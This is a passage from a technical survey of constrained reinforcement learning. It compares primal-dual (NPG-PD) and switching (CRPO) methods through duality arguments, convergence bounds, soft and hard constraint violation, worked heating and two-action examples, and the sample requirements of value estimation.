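Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ⋆) ≤ V_r(π⋆), which is strong duality. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves it for general classes of policies, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues obtain it directly from the linear program.

In the one-state heating problem, the curve is a straight line from a reward value of 4 at limit 0 to 10 at limit 10, so λ⋆, its slope, is 0.6. The multiplier is useful in itself because it gives the increase in the best reward value per unit increase in the limit. For example, raising the limit from 4 to 5 would raise the best reward value from 6.4 to 7.

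Even the exact multiplier may not single out a feasible policy. In the heating problem, the two settings are equally good after the penalty at λ = 0.6, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian, including the one that always chooses high and exceeds the limit by 6. The algorithm has to find the right mixture in some other way. It is therefore too simple to say, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does, that strong duality makes a constrained problem no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the fairly simple task of finding the multipliers.

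### How large the multiplier can be

The Slater condition supplies a policy π̄ with V_c(π̄) ≤ d − ξ. Strong duality then gives

V_r(π⋆) = D(λ⋆) ≥ L(π̄, λ⋆) = V_r(π̄) + λ⋆ (d − V_c(π̄)) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ⋆ ξ,

and hence

λ⋆ ≤ (V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π̄)) / ξ ≤ H/ξ.

In the heating problem, always choosing low leaves a margin of 4 and gives up 2.4 of reward value, so the first bound is 2.4/4 = 0.6, which is exact. The cruder bound, H/ξ, is 2.5.

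If the limit were 0, no policy would satisfy the constraint with a margin. D(λ) would then equal 4 for every λ ≥ 0.6, so all of those multipliers would be optimal and they would have no upper bound. With finitely many states and actions, an optimal multiplier exists even without the Slater condition, because strong duality for linear programs needs only a feasible solution. The condition also guarantees that the optimal multipliers are bounded.

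### The two updates

NPG-PD has a step size α for the policy and a step size β for the multiplier. At each iteration it computes

π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) · exp( αH [Adv_r(s,a) − λ_t Adv_c(s,a)] ) / Z_t(s),

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + β (V_c(π_t) − d), cut off at 0 below and at 2H/ξ above.

The policy step is the earlier multiplicative update, with the penalised reward in place of the plain one. The multiplier step adds up past violations. Both steps use the same policy π_t. The cap is twice the bound on λ⋆, for a reason given at the end of the proof. The user has to know some valid margin ξ to set the cap.

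With several costs, the policy step needs only one table of action values, for the reward minus all the penalties, and the multiplier steps need one number per cost. Ding and colleagues prove their theorem for a single constraint and remark that it extends easily to several.

### The convergence proof

The argument below follows Ding and colleagues, with costs in place of utilities. The algorithm uses exact values and starts from the uniform policy and λ₀ = 0. The excess cost e_t = V_c(π_t) − d is positive when π_t violates the limit.

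Neither signal improves steadily. If λ_t = 1 in the heating problem, the policy step shifts probability to low heat and the reward value drops. If λ_t = 0.2, it shifts probability to high heat and the cost value rises. What improves at every step is the penalised value at the current multiplier:

V_r(π_{t+1}) − V_r(π_t) − λ_t [V_c(π_{t+1}) − V_c(π_t)] ≥ (1/(αH)) E[ log Z_t(s) ] ≥ 0.

This follows from the performance difference lemma and holds for any distribution of starting states, as long as the values and the expectation use the same distribution. The last step uses Jensen's inequality and the fact that a policy's average advantage over itself is zero.

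The log Z terms are the ones that forced a small step size on CRPO, where a reward step and a cost step could each undo the other's gain. Here the signal barely changes between iterations, because λ moves by at most βH at a time. The gains in penalised value therefore almost add up. Ding and colleagues take the states that π⋆ visits as the starting distribution and sum over all iterations. The gains in reward add up to at most H, and the changes in λ leave a remainder of at most 2βH² per iteration. One more factor of H comes from the inequality above, and the average satisfies

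average of [ V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_t) + λ_t e_t ] ≤ log A/(αT) + H²/T + 2βH³. (1)

This allows a large policy step. Ding and colleagues choose α = 2 log A, which does not shrink as T grows and cancels the dependence on the number of actions.

To get a bound on reward alone, the proof has to remove the term λ_t e_t. It does so by following the square of the multiplier. Each update gives λ_{t+1}² ≤ λ_t² + 2βλ_t e_t + β²H². Adding these up from λ₀ = 0, and using that λ_T² cannot be negative, shows that the average of −λ_t e_t is at most βH²/2. Therefore

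average of V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_t) ≤ log A/(αT) + H²/T + 2βH³ + βH²/2. (2)

Nothing so far uses the Slater condition. Ding and colleagues assume it throughout, but the reward bound would hold with any cap on the multiplier, or with no cap at all.

The violation takes more work. The same calculation with (λ_t − λ)² in place of λ_t², for any fixed λ up to the cap, turns inequality (1) into

average gap + λ · (average of e_t) ≤ right-hand side of (2) + λ²/(2βT). (3)

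Let π̂ be the mixture policy of all T iterates, whose values are the averages, and let v be its violation. Setting λ equal to the cap C = 2H/ξ bounds the gap plus C times v by some number R. This alone does not bound v, because the gap can be negative: a policy that breaks the limit may earn more than π⋆. Strong duality restricts how much more. The touching line shows that a violation of v buys at most λ⋆v of extra reward, so the gap is at least −λ⋆v, and

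R ≥ (C − λ⋆) v ≥ (C/2) v.

The last step needs C ≥ 2λ⋆, which the Slater condition guarantees through λ⋆ ≤ H/ξ. If the cap C were equal to λ⋆, the factor C − λ⋆ would be zero and the inequality would not bound v.

### The bound and its constants

With β = 2/(H√T), Ding and colleagues state the result as follows for every T:

- the average optimality gap is at most 7H²/√T;
- the violation of the average is at most (2/ξ + 4ξ)H²/√T.

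Neither bound contains the number of states or actions. The 2020 version uses a multiplier step half as large and has constants of 4 and 1/ξ + 4ξ.

For H = 100, ε = 10 and a margin of ξ = 10, the first bound requires 49 million updates and the second 1.6 billion. The second figure is an artefact, because the 4ξ term makes the guarantee worse as the margin grows, even though a policy with a margin of 10 also has a margin of 1. Without rounding in the proof, the violation is about (H²/ξ + 4ξH)/√T, which needs only about 250,000 updates. The gap is then the bottleneck, at about 16 million.

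A smaller multiplier step balances the two. With β = 1/(H√(ξT)), and a margin well below H, the same proof bounds both the gap and the violation by roughly 2H²/√(ξT), so accuracy ε takes about

T = 4H⁴/(ξε²)

updates. The simplified argument for switching gave H⁴ log A/(2ε²). With five actions the two counts are equal at a margin of about 5. For ξ = 10 the multiplier needs about 480,000 updates and switching about 800,000. For ξ = 1 the multiplier needs about 4.1 million and switching still needs 800,000. These worst-case counts locate the difference: with exact values, room below the limit speeds up the Lagrangian method and does nothing for the switching method.

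The natural gradient matters more to these results than the multiplier does. Ding and colleagues also analyse the plain policy gradient with a multiplier. This method treats the action probabilities themselves as parameters and projects them back after each step. The bounds on its gap and violation shrink only as T^(−1/4), and both are multiplied by A·S·H⁶ and by the square of the largest ratio between the time π⋆ spends in a state and the probability of starting there. The theorem also requires the first policy to have a reward value at least as high as that of π⋆. With S = 20, A = 5, H = 100 and ε = 10, and leaving out the constant and the ratio, the bound requires 10⁵² updates. Ding and colleagues leave a less restrictive rate for future work.

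### What the multiplier does during training

The guarantee applies to the average of the iterates, and in the heating problem the individual policies are far from meeting it. With T = 10,000, the theorem's step sizes are αH ≈ 13.9 and β = 0.002. Each update multiplies the odds of high heat by exp(13.9 × (0.6 − λ)). The first update makes high heat almost certain, so the cost value is 10 and λ rises by 0.012 per update. λ passes 0.6 after about 50 updates, but by then the odds are so extreme that high heat remains almost certain for another 50, while λ climbs to 1.2. The policy then flips to low heat, and λ falls by 0.008 per update until it reaches 0 and the cycle repeats.

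One cycle takes about 260 updates, roughly 100 with high heat and 160 with low heat. The mixture policy has a cost value just under 4 and a reward value just under 6.4, almost exactly the optimum. But nearly every policy in the mixture either exceeds the limit by 6 or uses none of the allowance. The last policy does one or the other, depending on when the run stops.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, ran NPG-PD on a constrained problem with one state and two actions and saw its iterates oscillate. They object to mixture policies because the user has to store every policy from training, and because the constraint holds only on average over the random choice of policy, so the policy that runs may violate it badly. They add that in practice people deploy the final policy, which the guarantee does not cover.

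### Why the rate is 1/√T again

The cycle has its origin in the shape of the dual function. In the heating problem,

D(λ) = 10 − 6λ for λ ≤ 0.6, and D(λ) = 4 + 4λ for λ ≥ 0.6.

The multiplier step is a gradient step down this function, with slopes of −6 and +4. Because the slope doesn't shrink as λ approaches the kink, as it would near a smooth minimum, the steps stay the same size and overshoot. The dual function of every constrained MDP with finitely many states and actions is piecewise linear like this one, because for each λ some deterministic policy is optimal and there are finitely many such policies. Liu, Zhou and colleagues point out that gradient methods on such functions generally cannot converge faster than 1/√T, even if they solve the policy problem exactly for every λ.

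In *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2021) also conclude that the multiplier slows the whole method, since the policy optimiser could converge much faster. Ways to speed up the method change either the dual function or the multiplier step.

### Smoothing the dual function

*Entropy regularisation* adds a small bonus, with weight κ, for policies that randomise. Each λ then has a single optimal policy, which changes gradually as λ changes, so a good multiplier now gives a good policy. In the heating problem, the optimal policy chooses high heat with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(0.6 − λ)/κ)). Meeting the limit exactly requires a probability of 0.4, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.64 when κ = 0.1. The bonus also shifts the optimum, changing its reward value by up to κH log A.

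*A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2021) uses this in a double loop. The inner loop runs natural policy gradient until the policy is nearly optimal for the current multiplier. The outer loop then updates the multiplier with Nesterov's acceleration, a momentum technique. With T outer updates, the number of inner steps per update grows only with log T, and the error is of order 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, but only for the problem with the bonus. Solving the original problem to accuracy ε requires κ proportional to ε, which makes the dual function less smooth and brings the total back to about 1/ε² updates, no faster than NPG-PD.

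With a single constraint, Ying and colleagues do much better by bisection. A higher multiplier never increases the cost of the optimal policy, so the algorithm can try the midpoint of an interval of multipliers, check whether the resulting policy exceeds the cost limit, and keep the correct half. Each halving needs one inner loop, and the total is of order log²(1/ε). *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (2022) achieves similar speed with a small number of constraints, but according to Lu and colleagues, its rate holds only when ε is very small.

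The weak point of the results by Ying and colleagues is the assumption that every policy spends at least some fixed share of its time in every state, which holds if the starting distribution covers all states. Liu, Zhou and colleagues object that this is unnatural for safety problems, where a system should avoid dangerous states even at the start. The assumption also reintroduces a dependence on the number of states S, because the smoothness of the dual function depends on the smallest share, which is at most 1/S.

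Li and colleagues combine the entropy bonus with a quadratic penalty on the multiplier and Nesterov's acceleration. Their algorithm, AR-CPO, reaches accuracy ε in the original problem after about H^3.5/ε policy evaluations, up to logarithms and problem constants. It returns one policy, recovered from a weighted average of occupancy measures. In place of coverage they assume uniform ergodicity, meaning that under each regularised optimal policy the effect of the starting state decays exponentially. They consider this easy to satisfy, since those policies take every action with positive probability. Liu, Zhou and colleagues disagree, again because of states that a safe system should never enter. For example, if a robot can fall down a staircase and cannot climb back up, where it ends up may depend on which staircase it started near.

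### Changing the multiplier step

Liu, Zhou and colleagues avoid both assumptions with an algorithm called PMD-PD. It makes two changes. The policy trains with the price λ_k + βe_k instead of λ_k, where k counts multiplier updates, so the price contains the latest violation as well as the accumulated ones. An engineer would call this adding a proportional term to an integral controller, a standard way to damp oscillation. The multiplier update becomes

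λ_{k+1} = max{ −βe_{k+1}, λ_k + βe_{k+1} },

which keeps the price from becoming negative and needs no upper cap, so the user does not have to know ξ. The analysis still assumes that a margin exists. The inner loop also contains a regulariser, but one that penalises distance from the previous policy, not from the uniform one. This penalty fades as the policies settle, so the method converges to the optimum of the original problem.

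The resulting rate is log(T)/T for both the gap and the violation of the average policy. The horizon factors are larger, H⁵ for the gap and H³ for the violation. Without its constants and logarithms, the gap bound is H⁵/T, which drops below NPG-PD's 7H²/√T only after T = H⁶/49 updates. For H = 100 that is about 20 billion updates, and by then the gap bound is already about 0.5, out of a possible 100. By these bounds, the faster rate therefore helps only at high accuracy or with short horizons.

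Their experiment used a random problem with 20 states, 10 actions and a short horizon (γ = 0.8, so H = 5), for which the crossover formula gives about 320 updates. The error of PMD-PD fell roughly in proportion to 1/T, while the gaps of NPG-PD and CRPO fell as 1/√T. PMD-PD took only one policy step per multiplier step, so the method may work without the inner loop that its proof requires. This weakens the objection from Ding and colleagues that double loops often need more computation and are harder to tune.

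### Removing the step sizes

In *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022) accept the 1/√T rate and address tuning instead. They varied the settings of NPG-PD and CRPO on a small gridworld with a known model, and the performance of both algorithms varied widely. NPG-PD did poorly with the step sizes that theory recommends. The CRPO result qualifies Xu and colleagues' finding that CRPO's tolerance hardly matters, though Jain and colleagues were testing a competing algorithm of their own.

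Their approach separates the analysis from the choice of algorithm. They treat the policy and the multiplier as two players in a repeated game. The *regret* of a player is how much better the best fixed choice would have done in hindsight. Let R_p be the regret of the policy player, R_λ(x) that of the multiplier player against a fixed multiplier x, and U the cap. With exact values,

gap ≤ (H·R_p + R_λ(0)) / T, and violation ≤ (H·R_p + R_λ(U)) / (T(U − λ⋆)).

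Any pair of learning rules whose regret grows more slowly than T therefore solves the constrained problem. The cap on the multiplier must again exceed λ⋆. Jain and colleagues compute it by first solving the unconstrained problem of finding a policy with the lowest cost. Any policy whose cost is strictly below the limit gives a valid cap, and a larger margin gives a tighter one. This method doesn't require knowing ξ beforehand, but it adds one training run.

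For the learning rules they use *coin betting*. The algorithm starts with an imaginary sum of money for each action in each state and bets a fraction of it on that action's next advantage. The fraction depends on the average of past advantages, and winnings make later bets larger. The bets determine the size of each update, so the algorithm needs no step size. The gap bound is of order H³/√T, a factor of H worse than that of NPG-PD, and the violation bound is of order H²/√T. The extra factor arises because the regret bound scales with the largest possible penalised value, (1 + U)H, and U grows with H.

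In practice, dividing by the same scale, (1 + U)H, makes the updates too small, so Jain and colleagues replaced the multiplier rule in their experiments with a heuristic that has one setting and proved robust to it. On Cartpole, a pole-balancing task with two constraints, all three algorithms satisfied the limits and earned similar reward with their best settings. Coin betting's results varied much less when the settings changed, so it needed fewer tuning runs, which matters when each run uses real data.

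### A guarantee for the last policy

Lu and colleagues regularise both the policy and the multiplier in a single-loop method, which gives a guarantee for one policy that the user can deploy. Their basic version takes one regularised natural policy gradient step per multiplier step. It needs about 1/ε^3.5 updates if it starts from an accurate solution for the first multiplier. With K policy steps per multiplier step, the exponent becomes 2 + 3/2^K, which is 2.75 for K = 2 and approaches 2 as K grows. They assume no coverage and allow several constraints.

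Under these bounds, improving the accuracy of a single policy tenfold multiplies the number of updates by about 3,200 with K = 1, compared with 100 for the mixture policy of NPG-PD. Earlier guarantees for the last policy were weaker or relied on stronger assumptions. Lu and colleagues calculate that one of them needs 1/ε¹⁰ updates, and it applies only to problems of finite length. On the two-action problem where NPG-PD oscillated, Lu and colleagues' method with K = 1 converged to zero gap and zero violation.

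## Does switching reduce constraint violation faster?

Switching is not known to reduce constraint violation at a faster rate than primal-dual methods. Xu and colleagues claim that it does under function approximation, where a policy has fewer parameters than a full table. They give a rate of 1/√T for CRPO and T^(−1/4) for primal-dual methods, so reducing the violation tenfold would take 100 times as many updates with CRPO and 10,000 times as many with a primal-dual method. This matched the bounds available in 2021, but Ding and colleagues have since proved the 1/√T rate for NPG-PD in that setting too. The advantage of switching is in how far individual policies go over the limit during training.

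### How the slower rate arose and disappeared

For tabular softmax policies, switching does not improve the rate, because both bounds shrink as 1/√T. The T^(−1/4) bound comes from a separate theorem in the 2020 paper by Ding and colleagues, which covers general policies such as neural networks. The paper explains that strong duality may fail for such policies. The proof of strong duality mixes policies, and a mixture of two policies from a small class may fall outside that class.

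Without duality, Ding and colleagues fell back on a standard argument from online optimisation, which follows the growth of the multiplier. An argument of this type goes as follows, with e_t = V_c(π_t) − d for the excess cost, as before. The multiplier has no cap here, and it adds up past violations, so

average of e_t ≤ λ_T/(βT).

A bound on the final multiplier λ_T therefore gives a bound on the violation. Following the square of the multiplier, as in the proof for tables, gives

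λ_T² ≤ 2β Σ_t λ_t e_t + β²H²T.

The sum on the right is large only if the policies earn more reward than the best feasible policy π⋆. Let G be the largest amount by which their average reward value can exceed that of π⋆. Without duality, we only know that G is at most a constant such as H. With β = 1/√T, the multiplier can then grow to about √(2G)·T^(1/4). Dividing it by βT = √T gives a violation of about √(2G)/T^(1/4).

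The extended version of the paper avoids this worst case. The average occupancy measure of the iterates is always that of some policy, even if no parameter setting produces that policy. Strong duality holds for the set of all policies, so the touching line from the previous section applies to this one, and a violation of v adds at most λ⋆v of reward. The possible excess reward therefore shrinks with the violation instead of staying at a constant G. To use this, Ding and colleagues cap the multiplier at 2H/ξ, as they do in the tabular case, and compare the run with a fixed multiplier at the cap. The limited policy class then contributes only an error term, and the violation shrinks as 1/√T up to that error.

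The new bound grows faster with the horizon H. The 2020 bound on constraint violation is proportional to H²/T^(1/4) after T updates. The new one, for policies that apply a softmax to a linear function of features, is proportional to H⁴/√T. Ignoring constants, accuracy ε requires H⁸/ε⁴ updates under the old bound and H⁸/ε² under the new one, so the new bound is better only when ε is below about 1, on a scale where values run up to H. With H = 100 and ε = 10, the old formula gives 10¹² updates and the new one 10¹⁴, though neither is a realistic estimate of what a run needs.

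### Two bounds on different things

Even with equal rates, the guarantees differ in what they cover. The NPG-PD theorem limits

max{0, average over all t of (V_c(π_t) − d)}.

When violations are averaged over policies, a policy that stays 4 below the limit cancels one that exceeds it by 4. CRPO's guarantee concerns the set N₀ of policies that passed its constraint test. If the constraint values are exact, each policy in N₀ exceeds the limit by at most the tolerance τ, so the guarantee doesn't rely on cancellation.

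This matters when someone installs the returned policy. In the heating problem, the cost values of NPG-PD's policies swung between about 10 and 0, against a limit of 4. Drawing a new policy every day would keep average electricity use within the limit, but a single policy kept all winter would have a nearly 40% chance of exceeding it by about 6. Any policy that CRPO draws has a cost value of at most 4 + τ.

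Neither theorem bounds the cost of every policy run during training, and a bad starting policy can exceed the limit by as much as H − d.

### Soft and hard violation

Theorists who study the cost of learning itself add up the violation over all policies that the algorithm runs. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, define two such totals. Written with costs, they are

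soft violation = max{0, Σ_t (V_c(π_t) − d)},

hard violation = Σ_t max{0, V_c(π_t) − d}.

Soft violation lets policies below the limit offset policies above it. Hard violation adds up only the amounts above the limit, so it is never smaller than soft violation. Zhou and colleagues describe soft violation as the usual measure for budgets and long-run averages. Hard violation is more appropriate for a limit on collisions, because a later run with few collisions does not undo earlier damage.

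They also recall an earlier result that the soft violation can be zero while the hard violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes. This happens with NPG-PD in the heating problem, where one cycle has about 100 policies that exceed the limit by 6 and 160 that stay 4 below it. The excesses add up to 600 and the unused room to 640, so the soft violation is zero. The hard violation is 600 per cycle, or about 23,000 over a run of 10,000 updates. A longer run uses a smaller multiplier step, which lengthens the cycle but leaves the share of policies over the limit at about 40%, so the hard violation grows in proportion to T.

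Switching does better on this measure, at least with exact values and one constraint. Xu and colleagues do not state a bound on the hard violation, but the simplified proof for CRPO gives one. That proof showed that the reward gaps on reward steps plus the excess costs on cost steps add up to at most τT/2. A policy in N₀ exceeds the limit by at most τ, so by the touching line it earns at most λ⋆τ more than π⋆. If N₀ has n members, then

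Σ over cost steps of (V_c(π_t) − d) ≤ τT/2 + λ⋆τn.

The members of N₀ add at most τn of their own. Since n is at most T,

hard violation ≤ (3/2 + λ⋆) τT = (3/2 + λ⋆) H² √(2T log A).

The average excess per policy over training thus shrinks as 1/√T. Unlike CRPO's guarantee for the returned policy, this bound for the training run depends on the margin ξ, because λ⋆ can be as large as H/ξ.

Methods with a multiplier can also control hard violation if they change more than the step size. Zhou and colleagues study problems with continuous states, where the algorithm must learn useful features of the transitions. For soft violation, they use a standard multiplier update. For hard violation, they search for a suitable multiplier and accept it only if a cautious estimate of the policy's utility, which allows for statistical error, supports it. The hard violation of the returned policies grows as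 √K over K rounds. Their regret, the total reward lost relative to the best feasible policy, grows as K^(3/4), compared with √K under the soft criterion.

Those figures leave out exploration. When Zhou and colleagues also count the random actions their algorithm takes to learn the features, regret and soft violation both grow as K^(3/4). Under the hard criterion, both grow as K^(7/8). Ignoring constants, for K = 10,000, √K is 100, K^(3/4) is 1,000 and K^(7/8) is about 3,200. Zhou and colleagues add that none of these results guarantees that each episode is safe during learning.

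Their survey of earlier bounds suggests that the hard criterion is demanding. The three listed methods with zero hard violation all assume that the user already knows a set of safe actions. The two listed methods without that assumption have a hard violation that grows as √K.

### One state, two actions

A small example with one state and two actions illustrates both methods. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0. With γ = 0.9, a policy that picks the risky action with probability p has a reward value and a cost value of 10p. The cost limit is d = 4, so the best feasible policy has p = 0.4. The optimal multiplier is λ⋆ = 1, and always picking the safe action leaves a margin of ξ = 4.

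Both methods start at p = 0.5 and change the log-odds of the risky action by 0.2 times the signal. Switching uses a tolerance of τ = 0.1. The Lagrangian method starts with λ = 0 and uses a multiplier step of 0.2.

| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching: cost value | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.01 | 4.50 | 4.01 |
| Lagrangian: cost value | 5.00 | 5.50 | 5.89 | 6.13 | 6.19 |
| Lagrangian: multiplier | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.30 |

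Switching takes two cost steps to reach a policy that passes the test, then alternates between cost values of 4.01 and 4.50 and returns the policy with 4.01. The Lagrangian method raises the cost at first because the risky action stays attractive until λ passes 1. The cost then falls below 4 at update 9, but by then λ has reached 2.8. This high multiplier pushes the cost down to 1.25 at update 15, and the cost does not exceed the limit again until update 24.

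Over the first 24 policies, the hard violation is 13.9 for the Lagrangian method and 7.2 for switching. The soft violation is 0 for the Lagrangian method and still 7.2 for switching, because all the switching policies lie slightly above the limit. The mixture of the 24 Lagrangian policies has a cost value and a reward value of 3.50, so it is feasible but gives up 0.50 of reward. Which method looks better depends on whether one measures soft violation, hard violation or the quality of the returned policy.

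Other settings change the picture:

- If the multiplier starts at its best value of 1, the cost never rises above 5.00 and falls below the limit at update 6.
- With a multiplier step of 1 instead of 0.2, the cost falls below the limit at update 4, but then drops to 0.95.
- If switching changes the log-odds by 2 instead of 0.2, it alternates between costs of 5.00 and 1.19. It returns the policy with 1.19, whose reward value is also 1.19 instead of 4.

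Shrinking both of the Lagrangian method's step sizes together does not stop it from cycling, though. Each cycle takes more updates, but the cost value still swings between about 2.6 and 5.6.

### What the bounds predict for this problem

For this example, the table gives the number of updates that each theorem's bound requires for an accuracy of ε = 0.5.

| Bound | For the optimality gap | For the violation |
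|---|---|---|
| CRPO, as published | 2.1 million | 1.6 million |
| NPG-PD, as published, with ξ = 4 | 2.0 million | 10.9 million |
| NPG-PD, as published, with ξ = 1 | 2.0 million | 1.4 million |
| Switching, simplified proof | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| NPG-PD, same proof with a smaller multiplier step | 42,000 | 80,000 |

Under the published theorems, which method needs fewer updates depends on the margin ξ used for NPG-PD. With the true margin, CRPO needs about 2.1 million updates and NPG-PD about 10.9 million, again because of the term that grows with the margin. With ξ = 1, which is also a valid margin, NPG-PD needs 2.0 million, slightly fewer than CRPO.

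Tightening the proofs reduces both numbers by far more than the difference between the methods. Even the smallest requirements are thousands of times larger than what the runs above needed. In those runs, switching found a policy within 0.02 of the limit after two updates. A larger upper bound for one method may mean that the method is slower, or only that its proof is looser. Showing that a method is slower requires a lower bound for it, which neither Xu and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues prove.

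These bounds also rely on very different step sizes. The simplified bound for switching requires a change in log-odds of 0.001 per unit of signal, so the first 201 updates would be cost steps. The published NPG-PD theorem uses 13.9, the step size that made NPG-PD's policies swing between extremes in the heating problem.

### Guarantees for the last policy

In the tabular setting, the method of Lu and colleagues bounds the optimality gap and constraint violation of the last policy. For policies with function approximation, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Last-iterate Convergence Of General Parameterized Policies In Constrained Mdps*, propose a primal-dual method with entropy and quadratic regularisers. Its last policy has an optimality gap and a violation of at most ε, up to the error of the policy class, after at most about 1/ε⁴ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

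Both results show that a multiplier does not have to cause endless cycling. They do not by themselves bound the hard violation, since a run may go far over the limit before its policy settles. A bound would follow if the guarantee held at every update with an error that shrinks over time.

CRPO has no comparable guarantee. Its last policy may have just failed the test, like the policy with a cost of 4.50 in the example. The user could instead take the last policy that passed, which exceeds the limit by at most τ, but the theorem covers only the average reward of the passing policies.

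### Experiments

Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a primal-dual method on two simulated control tasks with two constraints each. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart along a track to keep a pole upright. It receives a reward of 1 per step for up to 200 steps, and incurs a cost of 1 whenever the cart enters one of five forbidden zones or the pole tilts by more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent receives a reward for swinging the tip of a two-link pendulum to a given height during 500 steps, and incurs a cost for applying torque while a link swings in a forbidden direction.

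The policies were neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, and both methods used TRPO for the policy steps. CRPO had a tolerance of 0.5. The primal-dual method's multiplier started at zero. Xu and colleagues tried step sizes for it from 0.0001 to 0.01 and reported the best for each task, which was 0.005 for Cartpole and 0.0005 for Acrobot. The curves are averages over 10 random seeds.

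CRPO brought the costs below their limits much sooner than the primal-dual method and then kept them almost exactly at the limits. The primal-dual method eventually met the limits too, but only after overshooting and undershooting them, and it earned less reward. Unconstrained TRPO earned the most reward but exceeded the limits.

These curves cannot support the comparison of rates made by Xu and colleagues, who take them as evidence for it. The primal-dual method was not NPG-PD, and the curves show the cost of the current policy, whereas the NPG-PD bounds concern the average over all policies. The curves do show the same delay as the one-state example, where a multiplier that starts at zero has to build up before it restrains the cost. The search over step sizes was fair in that both of the best values lay inside the range. But Xu and colleagues report no runs with a different starting multiplier,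 and in the one-state example that change alone removed the initial rise in cost.

Ding and colleagues did not test a switching method. In 2020 they compared NPG-PD with a purely dual method, which improves the policy several times for each multiplier, on a random problem with 20 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.8. With exact values, both methods' optimality gaps quickly fell to zero, and NPG-PD satisfied the constraint especially well. With simulated data, NPG-PD matched the dual method when it used 100 runs per update, and needed roughly a tenth of the computation because it has no inner loop. The extended version adds tests on simulated robots.

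Later researchers compared the two methods as baselines for their own. Jain and colleagues found that both methods earned similar rewards on Cartpole, which suggests that part of CRPO's lead in the original experiment came from how the primal-dual method was set up. However, the two Cartpole tests may have used different constraints.

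## How accurate must the value estimates be?

The policy update counts given so far assume that the algorithm knows every value exactly. With estimated values, the published guarantees for CRPO and sample-based NPG-PD both require on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, because each method makes about 1/ε² updates and uses about 1/ε² samples per update. Newer Lagrangian methods need only about 1/ε² samples in total, so a tenfold gain in accuracy multiplies the samples they need by 100 instead of 10,000. Comparisons in later papers list no switching method that matches this. The difference comes partly from loose proofs and partly from how each method uses noisy cost measurements.

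### CRPO's critic

CRPO's critic learns one table of action values for the reward and one for each cost. After the k-th transition, from the pair (s,a) to the pair (s′,a′), it changes a single entry of the reward table:

Q̂(s,a) ← Q̂(s,a) + u_k [ r + γ Q̂(s′,a′) − Q̂(s,a) ],

where u_k is a step size that shrinks as k grows. The cost tables work the same way. Suppose the entry for high heat in some state is 6, the step earns a reward of 1, the entry for the next pair is 5.5 and γ = 0.9. The new evidence points to 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95, so with a step size of 0.1 the entry moves from 6 to 5.995. The critic processes K such transitions for each policy.

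Xu and colleagues take the critic's accuracy from an earlier result on temporal-difference learning. With high probability, the error of the whole table, measured in the 2-norm, is at most a constant times H/√K, up to logarithms. (The exponent of K can come as close to ½ as one likes without reaching it.) Their convergence proof needs this error to be at most √(SA/(HT)) for every one of the T policies. Setting the two expressions equal gives

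K = H³T/(SA).

The value estimates must be very accurate. With S = 20, A = 5, H = 100 and ε = 10, the published bound requires about 370 million updates, and the error in each table of estimates must then stay below about 0.00005, for values as large as 100. The proof requires this accuracy because it multiplies the table error by about 3H², or 30,000, before comparing it with the other terms.

Xu and colleagues give four choices of K, which are inconsistent with one another and with this calculation. The table omits logarithms and constants and uses their T = SA·H³/ε² for the total.

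| Source of K | K | Total transitions, T × K |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem in the main text | H²T | S²A²H⁸/ε⁴ |
| Appendix lemma that sums the errors, as stated | T | S²A²H⁶/ε⁴ |
| Proof of that lemma | H²T/(SA) | SA·H⁸/ε⁴ |
| Theorem restated in the appendix | HT/(SA) | SA·H⁷/ε⁴ |
| Recomputed from the critic's error bound | H³T/(SA) | SA·H⁹/ε⁴ |

Every version has K proportional to T and a total proportional to 1/ε⁴, so they differ only in how they depend on the horizon and the size of the table. For H = 100, the recomputed total is 10,000 times the one in the restated theorem. In the example, the recomputed total is about 10²¹ transitions. It also uses the published T, whose proof drops a factor of H.

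The simplified proof for switching tolerates larger errors. If every entry of every table is within e of its true value, each policy step loses at most 2He, and the test is wrong by at most e. With e = ε/(16H), the same 2H⁴ log A/ε² updates keep the gap below ε and the violation at most slightly above ε. In the example, e is about 0.006 per entry, roughly a hundred times larger than the published requirement allows. The total number of samples is still proportional to 1/ε⁴.

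### Every policy has to keep visiting every pair

K falls as the table grows, even though a larger table should need more data, because of an assumption in the critic's error bound. The long-run distribution of states and actions must not be degenerate for any softmax policy, which means that every policy has to keep visiting every state and trying every action.

Temporal-difference learning corrects only the entry it visits. If the controller spends 1% of its time in some state and chooses high heat there with probability 0.001, that entry gets one correction per 100,000 transitions on average. A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, but this probability can shrink towards zero, and CRPO's updates push the probability of bad actions down. A single constant can therefore cover all T policies only if the visiting frequencies have a positive lower bound. The smallest frequency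 is at most 1/(SA), so the constant offsets the apparent saving from a larger table.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues' objection to coverage assumptions in safety problems also applies here. A simulator that can start from any state and action removes the difficulty, because the choice of starting points guarantees the necessary visits.

### NPG-PD with simulated runs

Ding and colleagues estimate values from the randomly stopped runs described earlier. Stopping every run at a fixed length would be simpler but would introduce a bias. With γ = 0.99, a value can be at most 100, and stopping after 200 steps leaves out up to 0.99²⁰⁰ × 100, or about 13. Random stopping avoids this bias but adds noise. If every step costs 1, the discounted cost is exactly H, but the estimate is the length of the run, which has a standard deviation of nearly H.

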